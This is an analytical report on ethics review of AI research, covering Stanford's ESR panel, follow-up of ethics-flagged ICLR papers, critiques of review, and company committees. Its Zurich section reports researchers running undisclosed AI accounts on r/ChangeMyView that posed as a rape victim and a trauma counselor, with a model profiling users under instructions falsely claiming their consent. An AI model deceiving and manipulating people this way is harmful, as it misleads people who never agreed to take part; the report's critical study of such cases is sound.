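Applicants and panelists often raised issues that the IRB is responsible for. Fourteen of the 35 seed-grant statements discussed concerns such as participants' consent or data security, and panelists made similar points about six proposals. Magnus recalls a team developing wearable robots that handled the risks to its study participants very well but did not consider the privacy problems the robots could cause outside the laboratory. The later instructions exclude risks to participants from the statement.

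The organizers also admit that panelists tended to act as reviewers when they were supposed to be coaches. One engineer complained that the comments criticized details of the statement and offered no new perspective. Another, who had gone through several rounds, felt that the last reply was "a little bit like busy work" and could not see how the process differed from an IRB's.

Some applicants wanted the panel to tell them how serious the problems in their proposals were. One complained of having no real sense of "how big an issue the board felt it was". The panelists had scored each proposal on this, but the chairs kept the scores private. Sharing them would have given applicants the information they wanted, though it might have made the process feel even more like grading.

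Applicants were surprisingly willing to give the panel more power. Twenty of the 26 survey respondents agreed at least somewhat that it should be able to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. In the interviews, engineers were more hesitant. One worried that funders would add a score for social good to the score for scientific merit. A medical researcher's objection seems stronger. An IRB gets into serious trouble if it approves too many harmful experiments, but the ESR panel would face no such consequences for its mistakes.

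### After 160 proposals

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for AI research worth over $67 million, according to a letter that Stanford HAI (2024) and scholars from the ESR sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of research. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, so the total implies an average of only about 30 in each later year. Magnus had called scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The founders had suggested having staff or graduate students screen proposals first, which they thought would halve the number professors had to read.

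Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequities in 60%, and loss of privacy in 45%. These figures measure what applicants and panelists thought to mention. The form must have had some influence on their answers, because by then it listed common risks with examples of each.

The list of examples in the form helped one team realize that somebody could use the algorithm it was developing to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic to find poisons. The team promised to publicize the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panelists thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help.

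At first the ESR could offer little help. In Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), Magnus says that researchers were asking the panel how to prevent misuse and "had no idea of what to do". Magnus and others therefore wrote a framework, published in a journal in November 2024. It recommends building protections into the models, such as restricted access, and proposes ways to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits. The toxicity case suggests that a panel of capable academics can spot a danger long before anyone knows how to mitigate it adequately. The letter does not say what the team did with its algorithm in the end.

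The letter responded to a legal change. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains that the CHIPS and Science Act directs NSF to bring ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its merit review, and that NSF had asked for advice. NSF applicants already have to describe their work's benefits to society in a section called Broader Impacts. Stanford HAI and its co-signers proposed that this section also cover potential harms, and that reviewers judge how likely a project is to harm society, whether it has a plan for detecting harm, and whether the team is qualified to deal with it.

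Stanford's ESR is a separate panel that meets after the merit review, whereas the letter advises NSF to add one or two people to its existing merit panels, because that would probably take less time than setting up a second process. Adding people to existing panels might well be the only practical option for a large agency, but it would lead to what the engineer in the first-year interviews had feared, a single judgment that mixes scientific merit with social good.

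The founders hoped from the beginning that other institutions would copy the ESR, and planned to share their forms, rubrics and example cases. They also reported interest from companies. *Vulnerability in research ethics* cites the Stanford process as a success and recommends that funders require ethics reflection in proposals, study designs and final reports. This is not an example of adoption, and the recommendation on final reports goes beyond HAI's own 2026 call.

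Stanford still runs the ESR. The 2026 seed-grant call, for about 25 awards of up to $75,000, requires a one-page ESR statement and lists the review's recommendations as one of seven selection criteria. But not every grant that HAI helps award has this requirement. Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, also from 2026, offers up to $100,000 for projects such as using AI to monitor terrorist threats or sanctions evasion. It requests one to three paragraphs on ethics and does not mention the ESR.

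## Does ethics review change the research, and what lies beyond its reach?

Authors who answer an ethics reviewer at NeurIPS want a paper accepted, and applicants to Stanford's ESR want a grant, so both have good reason to promise changes. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers keep such promises once reviewers can no longer affect the outcome, using papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference. The study used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of papers it rejects.

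### Following flagged papers to their next version

The team collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched a public index of research papers for later versions of these, read 601 likely matches by hand because authors often change the title or coauthors, and kept 446. For each pair, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

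| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

Seventy-six teams, or 17%, changed the research itself. Some removed identifiers from their data, and others added safety evaluations or went to an IRB. The 153 teams that changed the wording typically rewrote their limitations section or toned down a claim.

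Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, then left the concession out of the next version. The researchers suggest that authors engage during the discussion period because a reviewer can still raise a score, but after a rejection the paper goes to new reviewers who may know nothing about the concern. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it. At NeurIPS in 2021, when one committee flagged a paper, a second committee flagged it only about one time in seven, so an author who ignores a flag has a decent chance of not being flagged again.

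The authors interviewed did not see reviews as a reason to change direction. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had cut the part that reviewers objected to and recruited 5,000 people for a further round of annotation, but still described the main criticism as "really about my presentation".

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the issue, and the technical reviewers and area chairs would not learn of the earlier verdict. This remedy would take little effort, but it relies on authors being honest, because NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if their authors agree. It would also pass on mistaken flags as well as correct ones.

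### How solid is the 17%?

Mistaken flags are common enough to affect this estimate. If ICLR reviewers were wrong as often as NeurIPS main-track reviewers in 2022 (103 of 419 flags), about 336 of the 446 papers had a real problem, and the share whose authors changed the research rises to 23%. At the datasets track's error rate (50 of 81 flags), it would be about 45%. Even if every change answered a valid flag, as both calculations generously assume, most authors with a real problem left the research as it was.

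Rewording is sometimes enough, such as when a team obtained consent from its participants but forgot to mention it. In six of the 25 histories, the relevant practice already existed before the flag.

However, reviewers may have had less influence than the 17% suggests. Projects develop between deadlines, and some of the 76 teams would have added a safety evaluation anyway. Without a comparison group of similar papers that nobody flagged, we can't tell how many.

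Nishi and colleagues matched only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers to a later version. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the largest effect a reviewer could have, and the team acknowledges that the study would miss it. They also left out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Reviewers have the most leverage over those papers, especially when a conference makes acceptance conditional and checks the changes, as NeurIPS has done for a few papers. The interviews provide little evidence either way, since only three of the 25 invited researchers took part.

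The study is therefore good evidence that a flag on a rejected paper seldom leads to visible changes in the research. It is much weaker evidence about ethics review in general, and it provides no direct evidence about review before the work begins.

### Can researchers foresee the uses of basic work?

Many researchers doubt that ethics review of this kind could work even if authors took it seriously. Prunkl and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to impact statements, call it "notoriously difficult" to foresee the uses of AI research, especially foundational research. One learning technique may have a huge range of applications, and even social scientists who specialize in forecasting their effects find it hard. Prunkl and colleagues compare asking computer scientists for an ethical analysis to asking ethicists whether an efficient algorithm for fairness exists. A poor analysis could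 also do harm by giving readers a false sense of security.

They describe an experiment that supports the objection. Britain's engineering research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". But the applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines, so at least part of the problem was a lack of help.

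The best reply is that a review only needs to deal with foreseeable harms. Nobody can expect a theorist who proves a bound on learning rates to predict what will come of it, but a lab that trains a face-recognition model knows what people use face recognition for. Applications can also follow very quickly. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on ethics committees and AI by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, says that the first commercial text-to-image products appeared less than a year after the initial research.

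For harms that emerge later, the institute recommends reviewing high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again before they publish. Repeated reviews would catch some unexpected harms but give the committees more work.

### Are the reviewers any better placed?

Research ethics committees already struggle with AI projects. In 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute held workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and it also interviewed eight experts. Participants described committee work as unpaid and "thankless", and said that members often lacked the time or skills to review AI projects properly. A member may need to understand both machine learning and the field it will affect, such as policing or medicine. Institutional reviewers have also approved some notorious work, including systems that supposedly recognized criminality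 from images.

Reviewers also lack agreed standards. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM accepted a paper whose authors had used thousands of people's browsers to measure internet censorship without telling them. After long debate, the program committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues see this as a sign that peer review works less well when the peers haven't settled their norms. Seven years later, according to Luccioni and colleagues, NeurIPS reviewers argued over whether researchers could train models on data from public repositories at all.

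This is a serious objection, but it applies to IRBs too. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2011 survey in which some boards approved a project without restrictions while others rejected similar ones outright. IRBs are still inconsistent after half a century of practice, but few people conclude that medical trials should go ahead without them. That practice has given reviewers past cases to argue from. The institute and its partners wrote six mock AI proposals for training committees, and recommended that national research bodies draw up a "Belmont 2.0" for AI. Publishing the reasons for real decisions would probably help more, since reviewers could then see what others had judged acceptable.

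### Paperwork, cover and censorship

When NeurIPS introduced its impact statement, some researchers predicted that it would become a box-ticking exercise. Britain's main public research funder had already dropped the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. Social scientists have long complained of box-ticking in ethics committee review too, as *EthicAlly* (2025) recounts. The paper presents a prototype AI system meant to help researchers spot ethical issues and get through review faster. It may well do both, but researchers who can get the right answers from software have less need to think about them.

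A related worry is that an organization can use a completed review to deflect scrutiny. Prunkl and colleagues note that companies have an incentive to steer discussions of ethics away from how they operate. A decent answer to both worries is to ask for commitments that somebody can check, and then check them. The ICLR results are what one would expect without such checks.

Other critics think that ethics review has too much power. IRBs have extended their oversight from medical experiments to interviews and surveys, which critics call "mission creep". Prunkl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Philip Hamburger's 2004 article "The New Censorship" and another that treats IRBs as academic bureaucracies. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions documented cases of researchers who abandoned projects because of delays in review.

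If the complaint is about burden, it is fairly easy to answer. Committees can have one or two members give low-risk projects a short review, and many do. According to Prunkl and colleagues, surveys also suggest that researchers generally see IRBs as useful and necessary.

The censorship complaint is harder to answer, and it gets stronger when a board judges harm to society rather than harm to participants. Whether a study will injure its participants is partly a factual matter, while judgments about whether its findings will damage society depend much more on the reviewer's politics. The Common Rule's clause on long-range effects has faults, but it stops a board from refusing a study because the board dislikes the policies that the results might support. A panel that gives up this protection needs some other restraint, such as published criteria, a right of appeal or a limit on its power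 to refuse. But weak powers can also cause problems, as a case in Switzerland showed.

### The committee that could only advise

In April 2024, the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received an application for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. One would use AI agents in online forums, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

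The university told 404 Media that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). But the university added that the committee's assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding".

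From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 42.9% of them. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate model inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. According to 404 Media, its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

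The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. In a message that the moderators quoted in a public post, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), they apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. They also said the university's IRB had approved the study and gave an approval number. The committee had advised them to follow the rules, so citing its approval while admitting that they hadn't is the use of review as cover that critics worry about.

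The moderators added that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without going back to the committee. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which don't need to specify every study. That provision still appears in the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guide for applicants, dated five months after the scandal. A group application can last up to four years. Researchers must reapply only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they judge this themselves. The university had promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before experiments. The guide does not mention such coordination, though the committee may ask for it elsewhere.

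The faculty committee's weakness probably has a legal explanation. According to the guide, Switzerland's law on human research covers studies of diseases and of the body's structure and function, which a cantonal committee reviews. Research that collects only behavioral data usually falls outside the law, so the faculty committee reviews it.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher began the study only after leaving the university in September 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the formal warning that the principal investigator received. The committee also told the moderators that it had no legal authority to prevent publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because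 the risks were minimal. The researchers decided not to publish, amid public anger and threats of legal action from Reddit.

A committee with binding power might have stopped the experiment. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data. The moderators say they would have declined, so the first condition alone would have kept the study off their forum. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist, so a committee that made a binding decision in April 2024 would still have needed to review the study again once the AI had written its comments.

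The Zurich researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, which is true of their design. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments in which people consented to take part without learning whether their partner was a human or an AI. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the work. Because its participants knew they were in a study, it can't fully replace observation of a natural debate, but it leaves much less unknown than the Zurich researchers implied.

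The Zurich case was also easy in one respect, because its main harms fell on participants and their forum, and ethics committees have decades of experience with harms of that kind. The committee gave good advice but could not enforce it.

### Research that neither lever reaches

An approval number can mean different things in different places. The Zurich researchers had one for a study they ran against the committee's advice. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports in its checklist that it was approved by a departmental committee at Ben-Gurion University that doesn't issue approval numbers. NeurIPS allows for such differences by stating in its checklist that IRB approval may be required, depending on the country.

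Luccioni and colleagues explain that the conference did not require IRB oversight in 2022 because access to IRBs "varies greatly between countries". A strict rule would have shut out researchers who had no board to apply to. As a result, a team's local institutions largely determine how closely anyone looks at its treatment of participants. In international projects, by contrast, several committees may review the same work and disagree.

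Company research can avoid ethics review entirely, because a company that funds its own work and keeps the results secret doesn't need to apply for a grant or submit to a conference. In 2026, laboratory tests of AI agents affected outside parties, who had no say in the design of the tests.

Companies have internal review instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2021 and 2022 that it was in some ways better than university review. Company committees often considered effects on society as well as on participants, and had more money and full-time staff. One described returning to projects at several stages, including after publication, to see whether the harms it had feared had occurred. Another gave its researchers a list of banned public datasets.

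Some of these committees could halt a project, while others could only make recommendations, like the committee in Zurich. None of the company committees the institute spoke to had an outside member. Companies that did consult outsiders often made them sign nondisclosure agreements, some of which never expire, so an expert who thought a project was dangerous might be unable to say so in public.
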